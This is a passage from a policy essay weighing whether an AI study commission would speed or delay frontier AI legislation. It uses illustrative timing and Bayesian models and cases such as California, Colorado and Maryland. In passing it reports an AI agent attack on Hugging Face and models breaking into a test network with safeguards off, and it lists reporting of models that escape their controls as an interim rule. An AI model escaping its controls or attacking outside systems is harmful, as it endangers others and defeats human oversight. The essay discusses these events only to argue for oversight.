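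Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan has proposed a joint committee modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946. The atomic energy committee could send bills directly to the floor, a power that joint committees almost never have. Critics later accused it of promoting the industry it was meant to oversee, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

The Democrats' new majorities will let them bring an AI bill to the floor, but even with a fully empowered committee, they would need Republican votes to make it law. Hickenlooper estimated in his letter that they would probably hold up to 56 Senate seats, so they would need at least four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto would take many more Republican votes. A commission could help if Republicans who want some rules would vote for a plan signed by respected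 members of their own party.

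## What a delay means for frontier AI safeguards

A commission on frontier AI takes time at the start and may save time later. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how soon a law would have passed without it and how long a law would still be useful.

### When a commission saves time

Suppose that without a commission a law passes at a constant yearly rate, a. If a is 0.2, the law has about a 1.7 percent chance of passing in any given month, and the average wait is 1 ÷ 0.2, or five years. With a commission, the law can't pass for D years, then passes at a yearly rate of b. D runs from the commission's creation to the day legislators can vote on its proposals, so it includes delays in appointing members and months when the legislature isn't sitting.

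average wait without a commission = 1/a

average wait with a commission = D + 1/b

The commission shortens the average wait only if D < 1/a − 1/b. Nobody has measured a or b for an AI bill, so every rate here and below is illustrative.

| Illustrative case | a | b | Average wait without a commission | Average wait after the report | Longest D that saves time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlocked bill | 0.2 | 0.5 | 5 years | 2 years | 3 years |
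| Bill close to passing | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2 years | 1 year 8 months | 4 months |

A commission on a deadlocked bill could take well over two years and still bring the law forward on average, but a commission on a bill that would otherwise pass soon would almost certainly delay it, since set-up alone can take six months. Much of the disagreement between critics and defenders of commissions is therefore about how soon a bill would pass without one.

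The value of a can also change quickly. In September 2026 the AI bills in Congress looked deadlocked because the Speaker would not bring them to a vote. The Democratic majorities that take over in January may raise the odds. If a rose from 0.2 to 0.4 while b stayed at 0.5, the maximum length of a commission that saves time would fall from three years to six months.

### When a law has to arrive in time

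Now suppose the law is useful only if it passes within two years. What matters then is the chance of passing by that date, which follows from the same rates (e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718):

chance without a commission = 1 − e^(−2a)

chance with a commission = 1 − e^(−b(2 − D))

| Illustrative case | Chance of a law within two years |
|---|---|
| No commission, a = 0.2 | 33% |
| One-year commission, then b = 0.5 | 39% |
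| Eighteen-month commission, then b = 0.5 | 22% |
| No commission, a = 0.5 | 63% |
| One-year commission, then b = 0.6 | 45% |

For the deadlocked bill, the longest useful commission falls from three years to a little over 14 months. A commission can lower the average wait by ending deadlocks that might have lasted ten years, but a law that arrives in the fifth year instead of the tenth does not help if it was needed by the second. Zoë Baird's six-month timetable would fit within 14 months even after a six-month set-up.

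These figures make the commission look slightly better than it is, because laws rarely take effect on the day they pass. If companies need six months to comply, the law must pass within 18 months. The chance of that is 26 percent without a commission and 22 percent with a one-year commission.

The sudden loss of the law's value at two years is an artificial assumption, but a gradual decline gives almost the same answer. If the law loses about 39 percent of its remaining value each year, the longest useful commission for the deadlocked bill is about 13 months.

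The assumption that no law passes during the study matters more. If legislators kept passing laws at the old rate of 0.2 a year while an eighteen-month commission worked, the chance of a law within two years would be 42 percent instead of 22 percent. Several states did pass AI laws while their commissions were working, though most were narrow.

### How quickly frontier AI is changing

Nobody knows whether two years is the right limit. The best evidence on this is how fast models are gaining the abilities that frontier AI safeguards are meant to control.

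Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, above the earlier trend. They also report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months. If that continued, quarterly additions would quadruple during an eighteen-month study.

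Legislators can learn little about danger from an index of general ability, so tests of hacking skill are more useful to them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs such tests on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to break into a small, weakly defended network. AISI then built Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

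Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model's median success took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, no one was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results therefore don't show that a member of the public could use either model to break into a well-defended company, but they show how much depends on the safeguards, which developers in most places choose for themselves.

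Zero Energy took five months to design and build, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to "hold for a lot longer". A hacking test that a study commission chose at its first meeting might likewise be too easy by the time the commission reported. California's working group took almost nine months to report, two months longer than the gap between Mythos Preview's success in April and the November tests of GPT-6.2 Astra.

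The shortest estimates of the time available come from forecasters who think AI is speeding up its own development, such as the AI Futures Project, the group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. It also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028. A one-year commission created early in 2027 would report in early 2028, after both forecast dates.

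Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), puts the estimate at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the tests were. The public version of METR's report omits the evidence for its conclusion that growth in training compute cannot explain the speed-up.

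The forecasts have also been unstable. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75 percent. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's forecasts had barely moved. Three months later, the group inferred from METR's estimate an acceleration to which even the most aggressive version of its August model had given less than a 4 percent chance. Given the size of that error, the group could also be wrong about future progress by forecasting it too fast.

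Other evidence points to slower change. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six leading models, including the top two on its index, real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Rising test scores may therefore overstate how soon AI can do a whole job, including that of an AI researcher.

Real attacks have lagged behind hacking tests too. In September, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was warning that AI would help attackers more than defenders, but observers had seen no rise in attacks to match the record number of security fixes (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). By late November, the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).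 The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools that gave them no new abilities. The NCSC still thinks it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028 (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026).

The evidence that AI abilities are growing fast is much stronger than the evidence about when serious harm will follow, so a legislator could reasonably treat the time limit for passing a law as uncertain. Suppose a law is equally likely to be needed within two years or within ten. With the illustrative rates for the deadlocked bill, the chance of a law in time is about 60 percent both without a commission and with an eighteen-month one. A one-year commission raises it to 69 percent, so six months of unnecessary delay would eliminate that benefit.

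### What legislators gain by waiting

In the model, every month of study is a loss, but a study can also improve the law. In the 1970s, economists worked out when waiting for evidence is worthwhile. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land, which nobody can restore afterwards, before anyone knows what it will be worth undeveloped. They showed that keeping the choice open has a value of its own, so a planner should sometimes hold off even if development looks worthwhile on current estimates. Claude Henry (1974), in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, found that planners who treat their average estimate as certain will make irreversible choices too often.

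The same reasoning applies to a law that legislators would find hard to repeal. Suppose an AI rule has an even chance of being well aimed, which would gain 6 points a year, or badly aimed, which would lose 4 points a year. Evidence after one year will settle which it is. The table gives the expected total over five years, again with illustrative numbers.

| Choice | Rule is permanent | Legislators can repeal it after a year |
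|---|---|---|
| Pass the rule now | 5 | 13 |
| Wait a year, then pass it only if it is well aimed | 12 | 12 |

Waiting gains 7 points if the rule is permanent and loses 1 point if legislators would repeal a bad one. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to wait only if a mistaken rule would last.

AI rules fall somewhere between the two columns. Colorado's legislators replaced their AI law before it took effect, so an early rule is not always permanent. But New York and Illinois copied California's narrow definition of a reportable incident, and an error in three states' laws is harder to correct than an error in one. Companies that have paid to comply with a rule may also defend it because it burdens smaller rivals.

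Waiting sometimes leads to a better rule. The acid rain law of 1990 cut pollution more cheaply than the leading bill of 1983 would have. In AI, the thresholds in SB 1047 and SB 53 count the computing power used in training but not the extra power that newer models use to reason through problems. A legislator who had waited would have known to look for another measure.

The case for waiting weakens if evidence doesn't improve with time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow. A commission might finish its work knowing less about the newest models than it knew about older ones when it started.

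### When the harm is irreversible

In Arrow and Fisher's example, the irreversible step is developing the land, so caution means waiting. With frontier AI, the irreversible step may happen because no rule is in force, in which case the same theory favours regulating early.

Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is the clearest example of a step that a later law cannot reverse, because anyone can keep a copy. Epoch AI gave the open-weight model GLM 5.3 security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users. Bogaart and colleagues report that the model used the fixes to work out how to attack six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Theft of weights is just as hard to reverse. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for an advanced AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself.

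Suppose the example also includes a 10 percent chance that, without the rule, a disaster causes a loss of 100 points during the year of waiting. This expected loss of 10 points lowers the value of waiting from 12 to 2. If the rule would prevent the disaster, passing it now is worth 5 points even if it is permanent, so acting early is better.

But if only a well-aimed rule would prevent the disaster, half the expected loss remains, the value of passing a permanent rule now falls to 0, and waiting is better again. Advocates of early action therefore need to show both that the harm would be irreversible and that the rule they want would stop it. SB 53 probably didn't even require OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. If legislators can repeal a bad rule after a year, though, passing a rule now is worth at least 8 points and beats waiting, whether or not a poorly aimed rule would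 prevent the disaster.

Opponents of regulation can also point to irreversible losses, since a rule that holds back a useful model delays its benefits. The British government has used frontier AI to search its own networks and found "hundreds of potential security issues", according to Martin. A rule that kept such models from defenders could leave such weaknesses open to attackers. This is a better argument against a general ban on release than against duties to test, report and secure models.

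Arrow and Fisher's argument also assumes that evidence arrives whether or not anyone acts. Developers hold much of the evidence about frontier AI, so a legislature that waits for it before requiring disclosure may wait a long time. A disclosure rule is also easy to repeal, so it is a good candidate for early action even if legislators want more study before imposing costlier duties.

### Safeguards that apply during the study

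Legislators can put interim measures in the bill that creates the commission. These safeguards apply during the study, so the old rules do not stay in place until it ends.

Modest interim measures can make up for the protection lost to a long study. Over the model's two years, if a law took effect as soon as it passed, the deadlocked bill would be in force for an average of about four months without a commission and three weeks with an eighteen-month commission. Interim measures that began with the commission and gave 15 percent of the full law's protection would close that gap.

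| Interim measure | What it would require of developers | What the commission would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Broad incident reporting | Report within days if a model escapes its controls or enters an outside system, even if it harms nobody | How often controls fail |
| Outside testing | Let independent testers examine the most capable models before release and before wide internal use | Which abilities need a legal threshold |
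| Internal monitoring | Monitor AI agents at work inside the company and keep the records | How agents behave outside tests |
| Security for weights | Meet a minimum standard of protection against theft | How well companies resist attack |
| Notice of open release | Tell the government some weeks before publishing a powerful model's weights | Which irreversible releases are coming |
| Whistleblower protection | Protect all staff and contractors who report dangers | What companies have not volunteered |

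Some developers already have some of these safeguards. OpenAI says it monitors everything its GPT-6 Astra agents do, including their written reasoning, and that the model had to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use. A legal duty to maintain such safeguards would add little work for a company like this, and would stop it from dropping them under competitive pressure. It would also bind companies that have made no such promise.

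Legislators without their own threshold could temporarily use one set by developers. Under its safety framework, OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if, for instance, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. It has given GPT-6.2 Astra that rating. But a developer could avoid the duty by giving its model a lower rating, so outside testers would need to check the ratings.

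Congress has combined a study with an interim measure before. The National Research Act of 1974 created a commission on the ethics of research on human subjects. It also barred federally funded research on living fetuses, with a narrow exception, until the commission made recommendations. The commission did so in 1975, and the government replaced the ban with regulations the same year. The ban gave researchers a reason to want a quick inquiry, when they might otherwise have preferred a slow one.

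Those regulations also show how a temporary arrangement can last too long. They required an ethics board to review research on in vitro fertilisation before the government could fund it. The board lapsed in 1980 and nobody replaced it, so the government could not fund this research until Congress removed the requirement in 1993.

A sunset clause, which makes a rule expire on a set date unless legislators renew it, guards against that outcome. The date has to fall well after the report, for example a year later, so that legislators have time to vote on a replacement. If an interim measure expires on the day the report arrives, opponents can get rid of it by delaying the next bill for a few weeks. But a sunset clause does not guarantee that legislators will reconsider the rule. Sixteen surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed within weeks of the September 2001 attacks,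 were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended them briefly and then made 14 permanent.

When an agency can update a rule, mistakes do less harm because fixing them doesn't require a new law. In the five-year example, the ability to correct a bad rule raises the value of passing a rule now from 5 points to 13. California's legislators gave up much of this advantage when they took away the attorney general's power to adjust SB 53's coverage. An agency that can update rules can also weaken them, so a legislature could let the agency tighten thresholds alone but require a legislative vote to loosen them.

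Interim measures can also make a full law less likely. In the earlier gatekeeper example, suppose an interim measure raises the strictness of current rules from 2 to 5 and stays in force until legislators replace it. The gatekeeper, who wants 3, then gains 2 points instead of 3 by blocking the bill, which is set at 7. But the median legislator, who wants 7, gains only 2 points instead of 5 by forcing a vote. If supporters lose interest and b falls back to 0.2, the commission adds its whole length to the average wait for the full law. A sunset date limits this risk because supporters know they will lose the interim protection if they do nothing.

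A legislature that cannot pass a full law may also reject the interim measures. But a temporary reporting duty is easier to support than permanent testing or liability rules, and companies have less reason to fight it. After the Hugging Face attack, even OpenAI wanted a stronger SB 53.

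## How to tell whether a commission will delay action

Legislators have to vote on a commission before anyone can know whether it will speed up a law or delay it. They can still make an informed guess, because some clues are available when the commission is created. Others appear while it works and after it reports.

A guess about whether a commission will delay action should be based on its likely effect, which may differ from its sponsors' purpose. Tama recounts that in 2008 Barack Obama mocked John McCain's call for a commission on the financial crisis as "the oldest Washington stunt in the book". Two years later Obama appointed a commission on the deficit.

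Sponsors who want a delay may not get one. Rhett Dawson, who directed the staff of two federal commissions, told Tama that nobody can steer a new commission. President Bush appointed the Robb-Silberman Commission to relieve political pressure, but it led him to reorganise the FBI. A sincere sponsor can also cause a delay by accident, for example by setting a report date after the legislature has adjourned.

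### The signs

Some signs that a commission will delay action are supported by statistics, some by individual cases and some by reasoning alone. The statistics come from Tama's study of national security panels and Light's ratings of federal investigations. Both studies measure influence rather than delay, so even the best-supported signs are only indirect evidence that a commission will add delay.

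| Stage | Sign of delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| At creation | The commission takes the place of a bill that had the votes to pass | Reasoning, some cases |
| At creation | Only opponents of the rule asked for the study | Cases, which conflict |
| At creation | Earlier panels have answered the question | Cases, which conflict |
| At creation | No disaster or scandal came first | Statistics |
| On paper | The mandate is broad | Statistics |
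| On paper | The report is due too late for the next session, or just after an election | Reasoning, some cases |
| On paper | The commission need not draft a bill | Cases |
| On paper | A few members can block the report | Cases |
| On paper | Nothing happens if legislators ignore the report | Cases |
| On paper | No interim measures apply during the study | Reasoning, few cases |
| In operation | Appointments or funds arrive late | Cases |
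| In operation | Committee chairs hold related bills until the report | Reasoning, few cases |
| After the report | No legislator sponsors the proposals | Cases, interviews |
| After the report | No committee holds a hearing or sets a date for a vote | Cases |
| After the report | Commissioners stop campaigning | Statistics, cases |

### When a commission is created

A commission can delay a rule only if the rule would otherwise have been adopted, so the most important question is whether the commission replaces a bill that had enough votes to pass. Recorded votes are the best evidence of this. If a bill died in committee, a commission created afterward may be a consolation for the bill's supporters rather than a cause of delay.

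Vetoes are harder to interpret because a governor can veto a bill without appointing a commission, so observers have to judge whether an accompanying study made the veto easier. California's SB 1047 had passed both chambers when Governor Newsom vetoed it, and Senator Scott Wiener's office called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

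A commission's membership is a less clear sign of whether it will delay action. Fortune (2024) reported that Fei-Fei Li, whom Newsom chose to help lead the California group, had been a vocal opponent of SB 1047 and that her AI startup had raised $230 million. The bill's supporters had reason to expect a report against regulation, but the report gave Wiener grounds for adding duties to his next bill. Li's earlier opposition may have helped, because sceptics have little reason to trust a report signed only by people who already wanted the rule. A panel made up entirely of opponents would be more worrying.

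Commissions often study questions that others have already studied. When Newsom announced the California group, the state's emergency office was already working with AI companies to assess risks to energy infrastructure, according to the California Governor's Office (2024). The bipartisan House task force on AI made nearly two dozen legislative proposals in 2024, and its leaders later put many of them into a single bill, the American Leadership in AI Act, according to PYMNTS. Another general study of AI would probably find little new, but it could still be useful if events had raised a new question or if people who rejected the earlier proposals would sign the new ones.

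### What the text requires

The wording of a deadline can allow a long delay. About half of the statutes that have created congressional commissions since 1989 set a time limit for the first meeting, according to the Congressional Research Service. If a statute sets no such limit and the report deadline runs from the first meeting, the report has no fixed due date. Congress gave leaders 60 days to appoint a commission on manufactured housing, but the 60 days began only when the commission received funds.

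A report date months after the legislative session ends, like the one for Washington State's AI task force, is a clear warning of delay, and anyone can check for it on the legislative calendar. A date just after an election is harder to judge, because the election may help either supporters or opponents of regulation.

A high voting threshold can also keep a commission from making any recommendation. Congress required at least 11 of the 17 members of a Medicare commission it created in 1997 to approve any recommendation. In 1999 its leaders' plan received ten votes, one too few. The plan from President Obama's fiscal commission also fell short of the required votes. However, a report that meets a high threshold may win more support in Congress, so a high threshold is a sign of delay only if the members are likely to split.

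Requiring a commission to draft a bill saves time only if legislators want to use the draft. Congress adopted many of the bills that the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's staff wrote. Congress also asked a commission on a national women's history museum to propose legislation. That commission reported in 2016, but Congress did not authorise the museum until December 2020.

### While the commission works

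Late appointments can show that a commission is causing a delay, but they say little about motive, because sincere sponsors suffer them too.

A commission's budget and staff size are also ambiguous signs of whether it will delay action. The 9/11 Commission had about 75 full-time staff and more than $10 million, while national security commissions over three decades cost an average of about $3 million, according to the forum by Holsti and colleagues. A poorly funded panel may finish late or produce a weak report, but generous funding doesn't make legislators act on a panel's findings. Congress can make delays easier to see by requiring regular progress reports. For example, it required one commission on veterans' care to report every 30 days on how well government agencies were cooperating.

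The most useful sign at this stage is whether related bills keep moving. If a committee chair tells sponsors to wait for the report, the commission is delaying legislation, whatever its purpose. The Ohio House's *Lawmakers Pitch Study Panel To Guide State AI Regulations* reports that legislators proposed the panel while a bill on chatbots that encourage self-harm was scheduled for testimony. This suggests the proposal had not stopped other work, though committees might still slow down once a panel exists.

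How often a commission meets can also show whether its deadline matters to its members. Colorado's working group met more often once the 2026 legislative session began, according to TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026).

### After the report

A report needs a legislator who will turn it into a bill and press for a vote. In the forum, Tama agreed with the reviewer Glenn Hastedt that commissions need a champion in government, but noted that one sometimes appears only after the report, as Senator Joseph Lieberman did for the Hart-Rudman proposals. The lack of a sponsor in the first weeks after a report is therefore a warning but not proof of failure.

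Commissioners can look for a champion themselves. Harold Brown, who led the Aspin-Brown Commission on intelligence, told Tama, "I didn't do it. We didn't make a big push." Light's finding about durable investigations supports this point.

Tama found no clear evidence that commissions with fewer recommendations do better than those that make many but emphasise a few.

A scheduled vote is better evidence of progress than a hearing, because legislators can use a hearing to argue for something else, and agreement can fade quickly if no vote follows. The House task force reported in December 2024. At a hearing the following year, many Republicans who had supported federal AI rules argued instead for a moratorium on state laws, according to News From The States.

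In Colorado, the end of the legislative session set the deadline. The working group's plan still had to pass through "lawmakers and lobbyists who weren't involved" in its talks, as ArcaMax put it, but Governor Polis signed the new law less than two months after the group published its plan.

The most informative signs appear after a commission reports, when the time for study has passed. Legislators who want to prevent a delay have to rely mainly on earlier, weaker signs, while they can still change the commission's terms.

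### Combining the signs

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a probability based on new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds. If the odds that a commission will delay a law are 3 to 1, a delay is three times as likely as no delay, so the probability of a delay is 75 percent.

Each sign has a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = share of delaying commissions that have the sign ÷ share of other commissions that have it

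A ratio above 1 raises the odds of a delay, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. The figures below are invented to show the method, because nobody has measured the real ones.

| Sign | Share of delaying commissions | Share of other commissions | Ratio if present | Ratio if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaces a bill or rule that had the votes | 60% | 20% | 3 | 0.5 |
| Reports too late for the next session | two-thirds | one-third | 2 | 0.5 |
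| Has a narrow mandate | one-third | two-thirds | 0.5 | 2 |
| Has a forcing mechanism or interim measure | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 1.125 |

Suppose an observer starts with even odds, 1 to 1, and then learns that a commission displaces a bill that had the votes, will report too late for the next session and has a narrow mandate:

odds of delay = 1 × 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3

probability of delay = 3 ÷ (1 + 3) = 75%

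The estimate depends as much on the starting odds as on the signs. Given the same signs, an observer who believes that most commissions cause no delay and starts with odds of delay of 1 to 3 ends at even odds, or 50 percent. One who starts at 3 to 1 ends at 9 to 1, or 90 percent.

The last row of the table shows that a missing sign can be weak evidence. Few commissions of any kind have a forcing mechanism, so learning that a commission lacks one raises the odds of delay by only an eighth.

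Multiplying ratios is valid only if each sign adds new information. Suppose opponents of a rule asked for 60 percent of the commissions that delay laws and 30 percent of the others, a ratio of 2. Multiplying that by the ratio of 3 for a displaced bill gives odds of 6 to 1 that the commission will delay action, or a probability of 86 percent. But if opponents ask for every study that displaces a bill, anyone who knows about the displaced bill already knows who asked, so the second sign adds nothing and the odds are still 3 to 1.

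### Four AI commissions

The next table applies the invented ratios to four cases. Each case starts from even odds and uses only what observers could have known when the commission was created or proposed. Where a sign was unclear, the ratio is 1.

| Commission | Displaced bill or rule | Report date | Mandate | Forcing mechanism or interim measure | Chance of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California working group, September 2024 | SB 1047, passed by both chambers (3) | Unclear (1) | Frontier models (0.5) | None (1.125) | 63% |
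| Colorado working group, October 2025 | 2024 law, due to start on 30 June 2026 (3) | Had to finish in the 2026 session (0.5) | One law (0.5) | The same start date, so not counted again (1) | 43% |
| Maryland workgroup, 2025 | SB 936 failed, for unclear reasons (1) | July 2026, after the session (2) | Several subjects (2) | None (1.125) | 82% |
| Baird's proposal, October 2026 | Bills that leaders would not bring to a vote (0.5) | Six months, early in the new Congress (0.5) | Four broad questions (2) | Immediate safety reviews (0.5) | 20% |

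Newsom had promised to keep working with legislators in the next session, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). That promise has no weight in the table, because a governor who wanted a delay could have made it too.

California's 63 percent looks like a mild false alarm, since the veto, not the group, probably caused the year's wait for a new law. The displaced bill was a misleading sign because SB 1047 had enough votes to pass but not enough to override a veto.

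The forecast for Colorado was probably too optimistic, because the replacement law starts at least six months later than the old one would have, unless the courts had kept the old one on hold. The old law's start date did force a quick decision, as expected. But that law was stricter than many companies wanted, so its opponents had the most to gain from replacing it before it began. Argento and Gordon report that the governor criticised its "complex compliance regime" when signing it, which was another warning.

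Changing the ratios now, with the outcomes known, so that both forecasts come out right would prove nothing until the new ratios predicted new cases. One such change, giving an early report no credit when a strict rule is about to start, would raise Colorado's figure to 60 percent.

Maryland has no outcome yet. If its legislators pass a law like SB 936 in 2027, people will still disagree about whether it could have passed in 2026 without the workgroup.

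Baird's figure depends heavily on what Congress does with existing bills. A bipartisan House draft covering transparency and audits had been public since June, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). If the new Democratic leaders could pass a similar bill but held it until the commission reported, the ratio for a displaced bill would rise from 0.5 to 3, and the chance of a delay would rise from 20 to 60 percent. If Congress also dropped the immediate safety reviews, the chance would be 77 percent.

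Congress may never create the commission. The National AI Commission Act of 2023 went to a committee on the day its sponsors introduced it and advanced no further, according to CongressDocket's *National AI Commission Act* (2023).

### How the forecast can go wrong

A few cases cannot show whether a 63 percent forecast of delay was right. Testing it would take dozens of commissions with that same forecast. If the forecast is accurate, about 63 percent of them will have caused a delay. The scorers would also have to agree on when each law would have passed without the commission.

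The test can lead an observer to dismiss a useful commission. The Robb-Silberman Commission was created for an evasive purpose and the Hart-Rudman Commission was not prompted by a crisis, yet both led to major reforms.

A commission can also do well on this list even though its proposals are never carried out. After the Dilnot review of social care in England, all the listed signs for the period after a report were good, but ministers never brought the cap on care costs into effect. An observer should therefore keep watching until a rule takes effect, and ask who can postpone it.

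The chance of a delay is also not the same as the expected length of the delay. Suppose a commission has a 75 percent chance of delaying a law by six months and a 25 percent chance of bringing it forward by three years:

expected added delay = 0.75 × 6 − 0.25 × 36 = −4.5 months

This commission will probably delay the law, but on average it speeds the law up. A legislator might reasonably support the commission, unless the law is needed so soon that moving a distant date three years earlier has no value.

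Politicians who want a delay can also copy the signs of a commission that will lead to action. They can appoint respected members from both parties, promise to act next session and ask for an early interim report, and still ignore the final report. As more delaying commissions adopt a sign, its likelihood ratio moves towards 1 and it becomes less useful.

The Economy of the Future Commission Act, a current bill, would create a commission to study AI's effects on the American economy. The proposal has many good signs but doesn't guarantee action. It has sponsors from both parties in both chambers and calls for an interim report within seven months, according to MeriTalk's *House Companion Proposal Aims to Launch Commission* (2026). The commission would also have $5.25 million, subpoena power and a duty to recommend legislation, according to Congress.wiki's *Economy of the Future Commission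 Act of 2026* (2026). None of these features would make Congress vote on the recommendations, so someone who wanted a delay could accept all of them. The current sponsors show no obvious wish to delay safety rules, since one of them, Jay Obernolte, also sponsors the main House bill on frontier AI.

Drafting can weaken even the stronger features. A narrow mandate can exclude the question in dispute. A guaranteed vote can depend on a threshold members are unlikely to reach, and a very short deadline can leave the commission too little time to write anything useful.

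### Changes that someone seeking delay would resist

Someone seeking delay would find it hardest to agree to pass the disputed bill first, with a later start date, and ask the commission to propose amendments before then. In the earlier gatekeeper example, ignoring the report keeps the rules at 2, only 1 point from the gatekeeper's preferred 3. If the bill at 7 takes effect unless legislators replace it, ignoring the report leaves the gatekeeper 4 points away, so the gatekeeper wants the commission to finish quickly.

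Colorado shows the weakness of this approach, since legislators can postpone the start date or replace the law. But they must at least vote to do so if the statute sets the date, rather than leaving it to ministers as happened in England.

Interim measures would be almost as hard to accept, because they reduce what a delay can protect. A guaranteed vote on the report is a smaller concession if a majority still opposes the rule, but it could be a large one in the US Senate. Fast-track procedures let a simple majority reach a final vote, according to the Congressional Research Service, so 41 senators could no longer block the proposal with a filibuster. Supporters would normally need 60 votes to create such a commission, but only 51 to pass its recommendations. The rules should allow amendments, because otherwise whoever controls the commission could force a choice between a weak bill and no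 bill.

Sincere sponsors may also refuse these changes. They may not know yet what the rule should be, or they may need the votes of people who would reject a binding default. Refusal is therefore only modest evidence that a sponsor wants delay.

A sponsor's response to smaller changes is better evidence of motive. A bill can name the commission's members, fund it, set a calendar date for its report within the next session, and let work begin once most members are in place. These changes place little burden on a sincere sponsor, so it is hard to find an innocent reason for refusing all of them. Accepting them is much weaker evidence, because a sponsor who wants a delay can still ignore the report.
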